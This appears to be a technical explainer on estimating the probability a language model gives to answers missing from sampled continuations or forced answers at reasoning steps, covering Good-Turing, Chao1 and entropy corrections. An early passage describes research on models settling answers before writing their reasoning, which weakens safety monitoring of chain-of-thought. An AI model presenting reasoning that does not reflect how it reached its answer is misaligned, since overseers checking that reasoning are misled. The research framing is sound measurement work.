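# Estimating the probability a language model gives to answers it was never seen to produce during reasoning

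## What is measured at a reasoning step, and what a sample leaves out

Chain-of-thought reasoning is the text a language model writes between reading a question and stating its answer. It can run from a few sentences to many thousands of tokens (word fragments). Developers now train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought because the extra text raises accuracy on mathematics and science questions. The model writes one token at a time, so a researcher can stop it after any sentence and estimate how probable each answer is at that point. The probability of an answer, given the question and the reasoning so far, is the model's *credence* in that answer at that step. The term comes from the theory of belief, but here it means only a number researchers can estimate by running the model. The credences at successive steps of one piece of reasoning form a *credence trajectory*.

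Researchers want these numbers mainly to tell whether the written reasoning determines the answer or comes after the model has already settled on it. Some safety proposals rely on people or other models checking the reasoning for flawed logic and bad intentions, which works poorly if the model settled on its answer before writing any of it. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tracked two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on multiple-choice questions. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the final answer could be recovered near the start of the reasoning, well before a second model could find it by reading the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, early guesses were near chance and improved as the reasoning went on. This difference between the two benchmarks was much larger for DeepSeek-R1 than for GPT-OSS.

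Reasoning that no longer changes the answer still takes time and money, which is another reason to measure when the answer settles. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, report that the small model Qwen3-4B changed its answer in only 32% of queries and wrote an average of 760 further tokens after its last change. These figures combine very different tasks. In the unsmoothed data, the answer never changed in 97.7% of questions about which software tool to use, but in only 19.4% of questions with a numeric answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), by contrast, reports that fewer than 4% of the answers a model eventually got right were available after its first reasoning step. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, found that reasoning changed the initial answer in 65% of cases for distilled models,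 which learn from the written reasoning of a stronger model, and in about 25% for other models. They also caution that a flat trajectory does not prove that the model decided before it reasoned.

Much of this work uses multiple-choice questions, where measurement is easy. For example, Boppana and colleagues read off the model's probabilities for the letters A to D and rescale them to sum to one, so no answer can fall outside the list. An open-ended question has no such list, so the researcher collects a sample of answers, and some probability always lies on answers missing from the sample.

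### Two distributions at one step

Researchers use "the answer distribution at a step" for two different things.

The *forced-answer distribution* is the distribution of answers the model gives when it must answer immediately. To measure it, a researcher cuts the reasoning off, appends a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and lets the model fill in the rest. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did this 100 times after every sentence of 20 reasoning traces on hard mathematics problems.

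The *continuation distribution* is the distribution of final answers the model reaches when it finishes its reasoning freely from a given point. To estimate it, the researcher keeps the text so far, lets the model write the rest of its reasoning, records the final answer, and repeats. Bogdan and colleagues also sampled 100 continuations per sentence, and *Thought Branches* (2025) builds its distribution over outcomes the same way. This takes far more compute than forcing an answer, which needs only a few tokens each time. Bogdan and colleagues' traces averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens, so a trace of average length needs over 14,000 continuations.

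One of their problems shows how much forced answers and sampled continuations can differ. The task is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that five base-16 digits at four bits each make 20 bits. This overlooks that the leading 6 is 110 in binary and takes only three bits, so the right answer is 19. At sentence 13 the model says it will convert the number to decimal and then to binary, and from there the share of continuations that reach 19 jumps. Forced answers don't show this jump because the model has not yet done the calculation at sentence 13.

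A continuation credence is the average of the credences that would hold after each possible next sentence, weighted by the probability that the model writes that sentence. Its expected change from one step to the next is therefore zero. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) prove this for the probability that the final answer is correct in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, and the same proof works for any fixed answer. A forced-answer credence, by contrast, can drift predictably up or down. The two credences are equal when the reasoning ends, so the gap between them at an earlier step equals the expected change in the forced-answer credence over the remaining steps.

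To test how far forced answers and continuations can differ, Zhou and colleagues planted a false correction in the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model at 90 points where it held a correct answer. Answers forced immediately afterwards were correct in 32.2% of cases and repeated the planted error in 64.4%, while continuations from the same text ended correct in 93.6%. This is an artificial extreme; at 379 points where the model held a correct answer and the text was unaltered, continuing lowered accuracy by only 3.6 percentage points on average. All of these results come from mathematics problems and models of at most 8 billion parameters.

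The forced-answer distribution also depends on how the answer is forced. *VERS* (2026) compares two ways of stopping once four successive forced answers agree. Returning the agreed answer lost 13.7 points of accuracy relative to letting the model continue, while closing the reasoning and having the model write out an answer lost 3.9. Zhou and colleagues found less sensitivity in their own checks, but a report of a forced-answer credence is still incomplete without the forcing procedure.

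For the purpose of unseen answers, the difference is easiest to see with invented numbers for the bits problem. Suppose the model has written only its first, mistaken argument:

| Answer | Credence if forced now | Credence after continuing |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| 19 | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| Fifteen different results of arithmetic slips | 0 | 0.01 each |

Sixteen forced answers will most likely all be "20", which leaves 0.03 of the probability unseen. Sixteen continuations from the same text and model might give "19" ten times, "20" four times and two of the slips once each, which misses the other thirteen slips and leaves 0.13 unseen. Forced answers can also leave more probability unseen than continuations do. A model that must answer 47 × 86 without working may spread its guesses over dozens of numbers, while nearly all its continuations reach 4,042.

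### Answer classes and unseen mass

Counting answers requires deciding which strings are the same answer. An *answer class* is a set of strings that count as one answer, such as "1/2" and "0.5". For mathematics, a program can normalise the strings and check symbolically whether they are equal. For sentences, *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) describes the common rule that two belong together if each implies the other. Datta and colleagues, whose model wrote search queries, treated two queries as equal when their similarity score reached 0.9. Such a threshold does not quite define classes, because query 1 can match query 2, and query 2 match query 3, while 1 and 3 do not match. Outputs with no readable answer need their own class so that they are still counted.

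Merging two classes of answers can only lower the unseen probability or leave it unchanged, because a sample that contains one of the old classes now accounts for both. The finest grouping makes each string its own class. *On the Role of Unobserved Sequences on Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs* (2025) uses this grouping and proposes the probability of the unsampled strings as a sign of the model's uncertainty. With long answers, that probability can be close to one even if every string means the same thing.

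Write p_k(a) for the credence in answer class a at step k, under whichever of the two distributions is in use, and n for the number of sampled answers. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, use the same notation for the continuation distribution, with n = 16. The *unseen mass* M_k is the total probability of all classes absent from the sample:

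M_k = 1 − (sum of p_k(a) over the classes a that occur in the sample)

The unseen mass M_k is the total probability of the answers missing from a sample taken at step k. Statisticians call it the missing mass. If 16 continuations from one step give answer A 7 times, B 4 times, C twice, and D, E and F once each, then M_k = 1 − [p_k(A) + p_k(B) + p_k(C) + p_k(D) + p_k(E) + p_k(F)]. The sample frequencies of these six answers add up to one, while their true probabilities add up to 1 − M_k, so the frequencies overestimate the answers' combined probability by M_k.

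The *unlisted mass*, the total probability of the classes outside a given list, is much easier to estimate than the unseen mass if the list is written before sampling. If the researcher listed A, B and C, then 3 of the 16 continuations fell outside the list, and 3/16 is a fair estimate of the unlisted mass. When the list is exactly what the sample contained, the unlisted mass and the unseen mass are the same, and this method always gives zero because no sampled answer can fall outside the list. Estimating the unseen mass therefore requires other evidence, such as the number of answers that occur only once, which the Good-Turing estimator uses.

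*Coverage* is one minus the unseen mass, so it measures a share of probability, not a share of the number of possible answers. Two unseen answers could hold 20% of the probability, while a thousand could hold only 1%. *Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation* (2025) therefore treats the total mass of the unseen symbols and their number as separate quantities to estimate. McCabe and colleagues, however, define coverage as the fraction of all possible classes that a sample contains.

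M_k belongs to one particular sample, so a fresh sample from the same step has a different unseen mass. In the invented bits example, if all 16 forced answers are "20", which happens 61% of the time, M_k is 0.03. If "19" turns up even once beside "20", M_k is zero. The average over possible samples is about 0.018, a value that no actual sample has. Berend and Kontorovich (2011), in *The Missing Mass Problem*, give the general formula:

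average unseen mass = sum over all classes a of p_k(a) × (1 − p_k(a))ⁿ

An answer a is missing from n independent draws with probability (1 − p_k(a))ⁿ, and when it is missing, it adds p_k(a) to the unseen mass. Very probable answers add little on average because they nearly always appear, and very rare answers add little because their probability is so small. An answer's expected contribution is largest when its probability is 1/(n + 1), which is about 6% when n is 16.

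The average unseen mass is the figure to use when planning how many samples to take, while the unseen mass of the sample in hand distorts the credences computed from that sample. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) stresses that the unseen mass of a sample is a random quantity, not a fixed parameter, and *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) shows that the average is harder to estimate. Berend and Kontorovich prove that, when the number of possible answers has no limit, the average unseen mass can shrink arbitrarily slowly as n grows, so a large n alone does not guarantee that it is small.

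### Which measurements need it

Many questions can be answered without estimating the unseen mass. If the researcher names an answer before sampling, such as the correct one, its count divided by n is an unbiased estimate, meaning that over many repetitions it averages out to the true credence. For A this gives 7/16, or 0.44, with a standard error of about 0.12. More samples would make the estimate more precise, but it needs no correction for unseen answers. The answer has to be named first because one picked for being the most frequent in the sample tends to look more probable than it is.

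Measurements that describe the whole distribution are another matter. Suppose the true credences behind the 16 continuations are 0.40 for A, 0.25 for B, 0.10 for C, and 0.01 for each of 25 rare answers, of which the sample happened to catch D, E and F. The unseen mass is 0.22. Nothing about the 16 results would look odd under this assumption, and yet:

| Quantity | From the 16 continuations | True value |
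|---|---|---|
| Credence in A | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Combined credence in A to F | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Number of possible answers | 6 | 28 |
| Entropy (natural logarithms) | 1.49 | 2.09 |
| Effective number of answers | 4.4 | 8.1 |

Entropy, the sum of −p log p over all answers, is the standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. Raising e to the entropy gives an effective number of answers, the number of equally likely answers that would be just as spread out. The values in the middle column are *plug-in estimates*, which treat sample frequencies as the true probabilities and so give every unseen answer zero. The estimated credence in A has ordinary sampling error. The estimates of the entropy and the number of live candidates leave out the unseen answers, so on average they are too low and make the model look more decided than it is.

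McCabe and colleagues found the same thing in real models. They compared the plug-in entropy of 10 sampled answers, a common sample size in this field, with a benchmark computed from 100 answers and the model's own probabilities. Over five models and four sets of questions, the 10-answer entropy was too low on average. The benchmark assigns no probability to classes missing from its 100 answers, so the real shortfall is probably somewhat larger.

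A *normalised credence* is an answer's probability divided by the total probability of the listed answers. It also needs the unseen mass, because leaving that mass out of the total makes the credence too high. In the example above, answers A to F have a total probability of 0.78, so A's true credence of 0.40 becomes 0.40/0.78, or 0.51.

Samples give the weakest support to claims that a model "never considered" an answer. An answer with a credence of 0.10 is missing from all 16 continuations about 19% of the time, and its absence rules out only credences above roughly 0.17 at the 95% level. Not giving an answer is also different from not considering it, since a model can discuss an answer at length in its reasoning and then reject it. Published labels need careful reading too. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues use "never discovered" to mean that the correct answer was never the most probable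 one in the samples, which is a weaker claim than saying it never appeared.

### Other ways for an answer to be missing

The discussion so far concerns answers that the model could have given at a step but did not give in the sample. Research on hallucination, the tendency of models to state falsehoods fluently, uses the term "missing mass" differently. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the sample is the training data, and the missing mass is the probability that a new example is absent from it. The mathematics is the same, including its use of items that occur exactly once, so the two meanings are easy to confuse. *Innovation* (2026) distinguishes them in its notation, with one distribution for the documents in the world and another for the trained model's output. An answer missing from one sample need not be missing from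 the other. After working out a number, a model can assign it nearly all the probability even if the number never appeared in its training data. A model can also fail to produce, in 16 tries, an answer that its training data contained a thousand times.

A correct answer that the model cannot produce has a probability of zero, so it adds nothing to the unseen mass M_k. A large M_k is therefore no reason to expect the right answer among the unseen ones, and most of it may be further mistakes. Whether the model can produce an answer depends partly on the sampling settings. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues stop generation at 600 tokens and sample each token only from the most probable options that together reach 90% of the probability. An answer that needs a rarer token or a longer calculation has a probability of zero under those settings, so extra samples will never produce it. The same model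 might occasionally give that answer under looser settings.

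## Estimating the unseen share from answers that occur once

The unseen mass is the probability that one more continuation would give an answer the sample does not contain. A researcher can estimate it by holding back each of the 16 continuations in turn and checking whether its answer appears among the other 15. The estimate is the share of continuations whose answer does not appear among the others.

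In the earlier example, the 16 continuations gave answer A 7 times, B 4 times, C twice, and D, E and F once each. Holding back one A leaves six others, so A does not count as new. The same is true of B and C, which also occur more than once. Holding back D, E or F leaves no other copy in the sample, so each counts as new. The held-back answer is therefore new in three of the 16 tests, and the estimate is 3/16, or about 0.19.

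Nobody needs to run the tests one by one. A held-back answer is new exactly when it is a *singleton*, an answer class that occurs once in the sample, so counting singletons gives the same result:

estimated unseen mass = number of singletons / n

This is the *Good-Turing estimator*. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953, in a paper on the frequencies of animal species, and credited the idea to Alan Turing. *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* (Skorski, 2021) traces it to the two men's codebreaking work in the Second World War. Codebreakers had the similar problem of estimating how likely the next cipher key was to be new, given the keys seen so far. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai and co-authors, applies the same count to training data. It argues that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the data, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least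 20% of birthday facts wrong.

### Why the estimate is slightly too high on average

Each test compares one answer with the 15 others, so it measures what a sample of 15 misses, not what a sample of 16 misses. The average estimate is therefore the average unseen mass with n − 1 in place of n:

average estimate = sum over all classes a of p_k(a) × (1 − p_k(a))ⁿ⁻¹

The estimator is unbiased for a sample of n − 1 but can be biased for a sample of n, as Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, points out. The bias can only be upward, because a smaller sample misses more. Subtracting the average unseen mass at n leaves

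average excess = sum over all classes a of p_k(a)² × (1 − p_k(a))ⁿ⁻¹

The chance that answer a occurs exactly once in n draws is n × p_k(a) × (1 − p_k(a))ⁿ⁻¹. This cannot exceed 1, so each term in the excess is at most p_k(a)/n. The credences sum to 1, so the whole excess is at most 1/n. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* gives the same limit.

For 16 samples the limit is 0.0625, but the true excess is at most about 0.024, because that is the maximum of p × (1 − p)¹⁵. With the credences assumed earlier (0.40, 0.25, 0.10 and 25 rare answers at 0.01 each), the average estimate is 0.239 and the average unseen mass is 0.234. This bias is negligible compared with the scatter from one set of 16 samples to the next.

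### How far off a single estimate can be

With 16 samples, the estimate can only be a multiple of 1/16. If one of the rare answers D, E or F had been another A, the estimate would have dropped from 0.19 to 0.13, while the true unseen mass would have risen from 0.22 to 0.23.

Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, derive a formula for the size of such errors. Write N₁ for the number of singletons and N₂ for the number of answers that occur exactly twice. For large n, the mean squared error is close to the average value of

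(1/n) × [2N₂/n + (N₁/n) × (1 − N₁/n)]

The example has three answers that occur once and one that occurs twice, which gives 0.017. The square root is 0.13, so the estimate is 0.19, give or take 0.13. An exact calculation from the assumed credences also gives a typical error of 0.13.

Other distributions give larger errors. Rajaraman and colleagues show that, for large n, the worst mean squared error over all distributions lies between 0.608/n and 0.618/n. Skorski proves that the lower figure is correct, up to a remainder that shrinks like 1/n². The worst case is a model that spreads its probability evenly over about 1.17n answers, or 19 answers for 16 samples. In that case, the 0.608/n formula gives a typical error of 0.195 and an exact calculation gives 0.199, so the large-sample theory is a good approximation even at this size.

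A better formula could not reduce Good-Turing's worst-case error very much. Suppose one answer has a credence of at least one half and the rest of the probability is spread over an enormous number of others. Almost all of that remaining probability is then unseen, so estimating the unseen mass amounts to estimating the bias of a coin from n tosses. No method can do that with a worst-case squared error below about 0.25/n, and Rajaraman and colleagues conclude that no estimator of the unseen mass can either. In terms of typical error, estimators that use more of the repeat counts, such as those ecologists developed for counting species, can improve on Good-Turing's worst case by about a third at most.

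A small typical error can also hide odd behaviour in individual samples. In the bits example, the model forced to answer early had a credence of 0.97 in "20" and 0.03 in "19":

| Sixteen forced answers | How often | Estimate | True unseen mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| All "20" | 61% | 0 | 0.03 |
| "19" exactly once | 30% | 0.06 | 0 |
| "19" at least twice | 8% | 0 | 0 |

The estimate is exactly right in only 8% of samples, even though the two averages, 0.019 and 0.018, nearly agree. When a rare answer first appears, it raises the estimate by adding a singleton, but it also lowers the true value because it is no longer unseen. The estimate is more trustworthy for samples of this size in general than for the particular sample in hand.

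Researchers who want a guarantee for every distribution can use a bound from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. With probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate differs from the true unseen mass by no more than

1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/n)

Setting γ to 0.05 gives a 95% guarantee. The sample sizes below include the 10 answers that McCabe and colleagues call common in this field, the 16 continuations used by Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues, and the 100 used by Bogdan and colleagues.

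| Samples | Typical error for the worst distribution | Largest error, guaranteed at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 1.70 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 1.33 |
| 100 | 0.078 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 0.025 | 0.16 |

The unseen mass and its estimate both lie between 0 and 1, so an error bound above 1 is uninformative. Even with 100 samples, the bound is almost uninformative. Reducing it to 0.05 takes roughly 10,000 samples per step, or about 1.4 million continuations for a trace of 144 sentences.

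The bound is this loose because it adds up three worst cases: the bias, the scatter of the true unseen mass around its average, and the scatter of the estimate around its average. It is more than six times the typical error in the table, whereas a 95% range for errors that follow a bell curve extends only about twice the typical error in each direction. The typical error is more useful for judging a measurement.

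### When every answer is the same, or every answer is different

Sixteen identical answers contain no singletons, so the estimated unseen mass is zero. With N₁ and N₂ both zero, the error formula also returns zero, so it doesn't reflect the uncertainty in the estimate.

A direct calculation gives a more sensible limit. Suppose the researcher named the answer before sampling and the model gives it with probability c. The probability that all 16 samples give that answer is c¹⁶, which is below 5% unless c is at least 0.05^(1/16), or 0.83. So if all 16 agree, other answers could still have up to 17% of the probability, at 95% confidence. For n identical answers the limit is roughly 3/n, so it falls to 3% with 100.

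The researcher usually learns which answer it is from the sample itself, which calls for a small correction. The limit then fails whenever the sample is unanimous for *any* answer with a credence below 0.83. This is most likely when one answer has a credence just under 0.83 and a second has the remaining 0.17. The second answer adds 0.17¹⁶, less than one in a trillion, to the 5% failure rate, so the limit remains 17%.

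The correction stops being negligible once the sample contains two different answers. If a model has credences of 0.65, 0.175 and 0.175 in three answers, a sample of 16 misses at least one of the two less likely answers 9% of the time. The 17% limit, if extended to such samples, would therefore be wrong 9% of the time instead of 5%. The Good-Turing estimate is just as uninformative here, because it is also zero for a sample of nine As and seven Bs.

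At the other extreme, if all 16 answers are different, each is a singleton and the estimate is 1. This is always too high, because the answers in the sample must have some probability. The error can be large. If a model has 46 equally likely answers, 16 samples are all different about 5% of the time, and the 30 answers left over then hold only 65% of the probability. If just two of the 16 answers agree, two singletons disappear and the estimate falls from 1 to 14/16, or 0.875.

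With long free-text replies, an estimate of 1 may mean only that the researcher counted every string as its own class.

### Why no estimator is accurate for every distribution

The errors so far are differences between the estimated and true unseen mass. An error of 0.01 hardly matters when the unseen mass is 0.20, but is ten times the true value when it is 0.001. Relative error matters whenever the next step takes a logarithm, because the logarithm of a small probability depends on its order of magnitude.

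Mossel and Ohannessian (2019), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, prove that no estimator has a small relative error for every distribution, however large the sample. They give a simple example that shows most of the difficulty. Suppose we draw 16 answers from each of two models, one with a credence of 1 − 1/256 in its main answer and the other with a credence of 1 − 1/25,600. The first gives 16 identical answers 94% of the time, and the second nearly always does. When both do, any estimator has to return the same number for both models, although one unseen mass is 100 times the other, so the estimate is wrong by a factor of at least ten for one of them.

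In this example the distribution changes with the sample size, but the theorem shows that estimation can stay hard for a fixed distribution too, however large the sample. The proof starts from answers with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. It then splits each probability after the first between two answers, one getting a quarter and the other three quarters, in an order the estimator is not given. At certain sample sizes there is always some chance that the sample contains everything up to the first answer of a pair and nothing beyond it. The estimator then cannot determine whether the unseen answer of that pair is the more or the less probable one. The two possible values of the unseen mass are in the ratio 7 to 5, so any estimate is off by at least a sixth of the true value for one of them. For any estimator, some choice of splits makes this keep happening as the sample grows.

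The theorem states a principle and doesn't measure how badly estimators do in practice. Its proof guarantees only that the relative error exceeds 0.0001 with probability above 0.0001, and Mossel and Ohannessian say they made no real effort to improve these constants.

The unseen share is easier to estimate for distributions with heavy tails, where so much of the probability lies on rare answers that new ones keep appearing as the sample grows. In an earlier version of the paper, Mossel and Ohannessian (2015) state that Good-Turing's relative error goes to zero on the condition that the expected number of singletons grows without limit. As with any count, the number of singletons varies less relative to its size as it gets larger. A count of two could easily have been one or four, while a count of 200 would vary by a few percent.

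If the answers have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the expected number of singletons stays near 1.4 at any sample size, so the estimate depends on one or two answers. If the probabilities instead fall as one over the square of the rank, the expected number is about 7 in a sample of 100 and about 70 in a sample of 10,000. A larger sample therefore reduces the relative error in the second case but not in the first.

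In *Distribution-Dependent Performance of the Good-Turing Estimator for the Missing Mass*, Ohannessian and Dahleh make a related comparison between Good-Turing and always guessing 1/n, where n is the number of samples. For distributions whose tails are lighter than the halving case, this guess eventually matches Good-Turing's performance guarantees, even though it ignores the data. No fixed guess does so for heavy tails. The result doesn't justify guessing 1/n with 16 samples, even when the tail is light. The 28-answer example has the lightest possible tail, since the list of answers ends, but its average unseen mass is above 1/n for every sample size from 2 to 475. At 16 samples, the guess would be 0.06 and the true average is 0.23.

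A researcher who knows the shape of the distribution can do better. Mossel and Ohannessian show that if the probabilities are known to fall by a constant factor from each answer to the next, estimating that factor is enough to estimate the unseen mass with small relative error. A researcher is unlikely to know this about a model's answers at a given step, and 16 samples are far too few to check it.

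### Which samples the estimator can use

The leave-one-out argument requires samples drawn independently from the same distribution. Many traditional uses of the estimator do not strictly meet this requirement. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* notes that the words of a sentence depend on the words before them, and that the units in a strand of DNA are not independent either.

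Continuations sampled from a language model fit the assumption much better. They are independent by construction if each one starts from the same text, uses the same settings and has its own random numbers. The tokens within a continuation depend on one another, but this doesn't matter because each continuation contributes only its final answer. Forced answers sampled separately from the same text also fit the assumption.

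Several convenient shortcuts break the assumption:

- **Asking for a list in one reply.** A model asked for ten possible answers will normally avoid repeating itself. All ten are then singletons and the estimate is 1, whatever the model's credences are.
- **Always taking the most probable token.** Repeated runs will then give essentially the same text, so the estimate is zero even when the model is very uncertain.
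- **Sampling until an answer repeats.** The stopping rule guarantees a repeat at the end, so the number of singletons partly reflects the rule.
- **Pooling continuations from different steps.** The credences change between steps, so the samples do not share one distribution. Leave-one-out tests across steps need their own design.

### How grouping errors change the estimate

The estimator also depends on answers being grouped correctly, and grouping mistakes can easily matter more than everything above. Suppose all 16 continuations give one half, but one writes it as "0.50", another as "one half", and the rest as "1/2". If the program that compares answers treats these as different, the sample seems to contain two singletons. The estimate becomes 2/16, or 0.125, when the true unseen mass may be close to zero.

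A mistake raises the estimate only if it creates singletons. If both stray answers had been "0.50", they would have formed a false class of two and left the estimate at zero. In a sense, the estimate is still correct for the classes the program uses, because if the program treats every unusual spelling as a new answer, the next continuation might well contain another "new answer".

Mistakenly merging different answers has the opposite effect and lowers the estimate. In the original example, putting D and E in one class removes two singletons and cuts the estimate from 3/16 to 1/16. Putting D, E and F in one class reduces it to zero.

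When a program uses a similarity threshold like that of Datta and colleagues, the order in which it compares answers can also change the estimate. Suppose query 2 matches queries 1 and 3, which do not match each other, and the program compares each new query with the first member of each class. If it starts from query 2, it puts all three in one class. If it starts from query 1 and then reads query 2, it leaves query 3 as a singleton. With 16 samples, that extra singleton raises the estimate by 0.06.

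More samples reduce the scatter of the estimate but don't correct grouping errors, so a wrong estimate can look precise. If a program fails to recognise 5% of answers and puts each in its own class, a model that always gives the same answer will have an estimated unseen mass of about 0.05 with either 16 or 16,000 samples.

Singletons are easy to check by hand because a sample of 16 rarely has more than a few. The researcher can compare each one with the other classes to find false splits, which inflate the estimate. Finding false merges takes longer because the researcher has to read through the larger classes for answers that do not belong.

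## Corrections borrowed from counting species

Ecologists have long dealt with a similar problem, that of unseen species. An ecologist who sets insect traps catches some species many times and others once, and misses the rest. Answer classes correspond to species, and sampled answers to captured insects. The unseen mass corresponds to the chance that the next insect caught belongs to a species the traps haven't caught yet.

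Ecologists usually want quantities other than the unseen mass, such as the number of species in a forest or their diversity (often measured by entropy), so a researcher who borrows one of their formulas has to check which quantity it estimates. In the running example, 16 continuations gave answer A 7 times, B 4 times, C twice, and D, E and F once each. The assumed true credences were 0.40 for A, 0.25 for B, 0.10 for C and 0.01 for each of 25 rare answers.

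| Quantity | What it measures | True value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen mass | Total probability of the missing answers | 0.22 |
| Number of unseen answers | How many answers are missing | 22 |
| Entropy | How spread out all the answers are | 2.09 |

None of these quantities determines the others. If a single unseen answer had the whole 0.22 probability, the unseen mass would stay the same, but the number of unseen answers would fall from 22 to 1 and the entropy from 2.09 to 1.41.

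### Two counts from the same singletons

Write d for the number of different answers in the sample, which is 6 here, and N₁ and N₂ for the numbers of answers that occur once and twice. McCabe and colleagues convert the Good-Turing estimate into a total number of answers:

estimated number of answers = d × n / (n − N₁)

This gives 6 × 16/13, or 7.4. McCabe and colleagues define coverage as the share of answer classes that are in the sample, but Good-Turing estimates the share of probability that the sampled answers have, here 13/16. The formula uses the second share in place of the first. The two are equal when the sample contains every answer, or when the sampled answers are as probable on average as the unseen ones, for instance when all answers are equally likely. In the example they are far apart, because the six sampled answers have 78% of the probability but make up only 21% of the 28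 answers. Probable answers are more likely to enter a sample, so the formula usually gives too low a count.

Anne Chao's estimator, known as Chao1, starts from the same singletons but compares them with the answers that occur twice. Its basic form is

estimated number of answers = d + N₁² / (2N₂)

which gives 6 + 9/2, or 10.5. To see where the formula comes from, suppose all the rare answers have the same small credence p. The numbers of them that occur zero times, once and twice are then roughly in the ratio 1 to np to (np)²/2. Squaring the middle number and dividing by twice the last gives the first, which is the number of unseen answers.

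When credences differ, the formula gives a lower bound on the average number of unseen answers, apart from a factor of (n − 1)/n. *STADS* (2018) applies species counting to software testing, treating program behaviours as the species and test inputs as the samples. It states that the unseen species and the singletons must have about the same chance of detection for Chao2, a close relative of Chao1, to be unbiased.

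In the example, nearly all the unseen answers and singletons have a credence of 0.01, but the estimate is still much too low. Even using the average values of N₁ and N₂ instead of the observed ones gives a bound of about 10 unseen answers, while the true average is 21.5. The bound is low because B and C, which are far more probable, account for over half of the answers expected to occur exactly twice. This makes the rare answers look more probable, and therefore fewer, than they are.

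A lower bound can also look misleadingly precise. *Species richness estimation with high diversity but spurious singletons* (2016) compares several estimators on microbes in a sample of Hawaiian soil. Chao1 gave 3,182 species with a standard error of 89, while another method gave 5,772 with a standard error of 4,217. Chao1 estimates a lower bound, so its small standard error is little help in judging how many species the soil contains.

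Comparisons between estimators are confusing when their targets differ. In *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) asked a language model 15 times which oil producer is a close ally of the United States. The replies formed six classes, including three singletons and two classes that occurred twice. For their comparison, they assumed 21 unseen answers with a credence of 0.01 each. Chao1 estimates the total number of unseen answers, and its estimate of 2.25 is far below 21. They call it an overshoot because they compare it with the number of new answers expected from five more replies, which is only about one.

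Grouping errors affect Chao1 more than they affect the unseen mass, because the formula squares the number of singletons. If answer F in the running example turns out to be another spelling of A, the Good-Turing estimate falls from 0.19 to 0.13 and Chao1 from 10.5 to 7. Ecologists have the same problem when they misidentify an animal, and *Richness estimation with species identity error* (2020) proposes an adjustment for it. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) more simply treats its Good-Turing figures as upper bounds, because its grouping method leaves some paraphrases separate, which inflates the number of singletons.

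### Why plug-in entropy is too low

Plug-in entropy leaves out unseen answers, but it would be too low on average even if the sample contained every answer. Suppose a model gives two answers a probability of one half each, so the true entropy is 0.69. A sample that splits evenly gives exactly 0.69 and every other split gives less, so the average is below the true value. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (Arora, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) proves that the average is at most the true entropy for any distribution.

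Arora and colleagues also show that this bias can affect research findings. Mutual information, a measure of association, can be computed as the difference between two entropies, whose estimates may have different biases. They repeated an earlier study of the association between inanimate nouns and the adjectives that modify them. In Italian, replacing plug-in entropy with a better estimator reduced the estimated association from 20% to 11% of its maximum.

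The oldest correction, by Miller and Madow, adds (S − 1)/(2n) to the plug-in entropy, where S is the number of possible answers. In the running example, this raises the estimate from 1.49 to 1.64 if S is 6, the number of answers in the sample, and to 2.33 if S is 28, the true number. The true entropy is 2.09, so the first estimate is too low and the second too high.

### The Chao-Shen estimator

Chao and Shen's method needs no estimate of the number of answers. It has two steps:

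1. Multiply every sample frequency by the estimated coverage, 1 − N₁/n. This sets aside some probability for unseen answers.
2. Compute −p log p for each sampled answer, where p is the reduced frequency, and divide by the chance that such an answer appears in the sample at all, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The division lets the sampled answers stand in for similar ones that the sample missed. If an answer of some credence has only a 50% chance of appearing, a sample catches about half of the answers like it, so each one caught should count twice. This weighting is called the Horvitz-Thompson method. For the 16 continuations, the calculation is:

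| Answer | Frequency | Frequency × 13/16 | −p log p | Chance of appearing | Weighted term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.438 | 0.355 | 0.368 | 0.999 | 0.368 |
| B | 0.250 | 0.203 | 0.324 | 0.974 | 0.333 |
| C | 0.125 | 0.102 | 0.232 | 0.820 | 0.283 |
| D, E and F, each | 0.063 | 0.051 | 0.151 | 0.566 | 0.268 |
| Total | 1.000 | 0.813 | 1.378 | | 1.787 |

The first step alone lowers the entropy from 1.49 to 1.38, because the reserved probability doesn't yet contribute anything. The weighting then raises it to 1.79, which closes about half the gap to the true value of 2.09.

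The method fails when all the answers are different, because the estimated coverage is then zero. Arora and colleagues avoid this by counting one fewer singleton than the sample contains. When the sample contains no singletons, the estimated coverage is one and the first step changes nothing.

### When to scale a credence

Whether the first Chao-Shen step corrects a credence properly depends on how the answer came to be on the list. A to F are on the list because the sample contained them, so their frequencies add up to too high a total. Multiplying by the estimated coverage corrects that total on average, apart from Good-Turing's small upward bias.

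An answer the researcher named before sampling needs no such correction, because its frequency is already right on average. If the researcher named A in advance and scaled its frequency anyway, the estimate would average 0.31 over many samples, below the true credence of 0.40.

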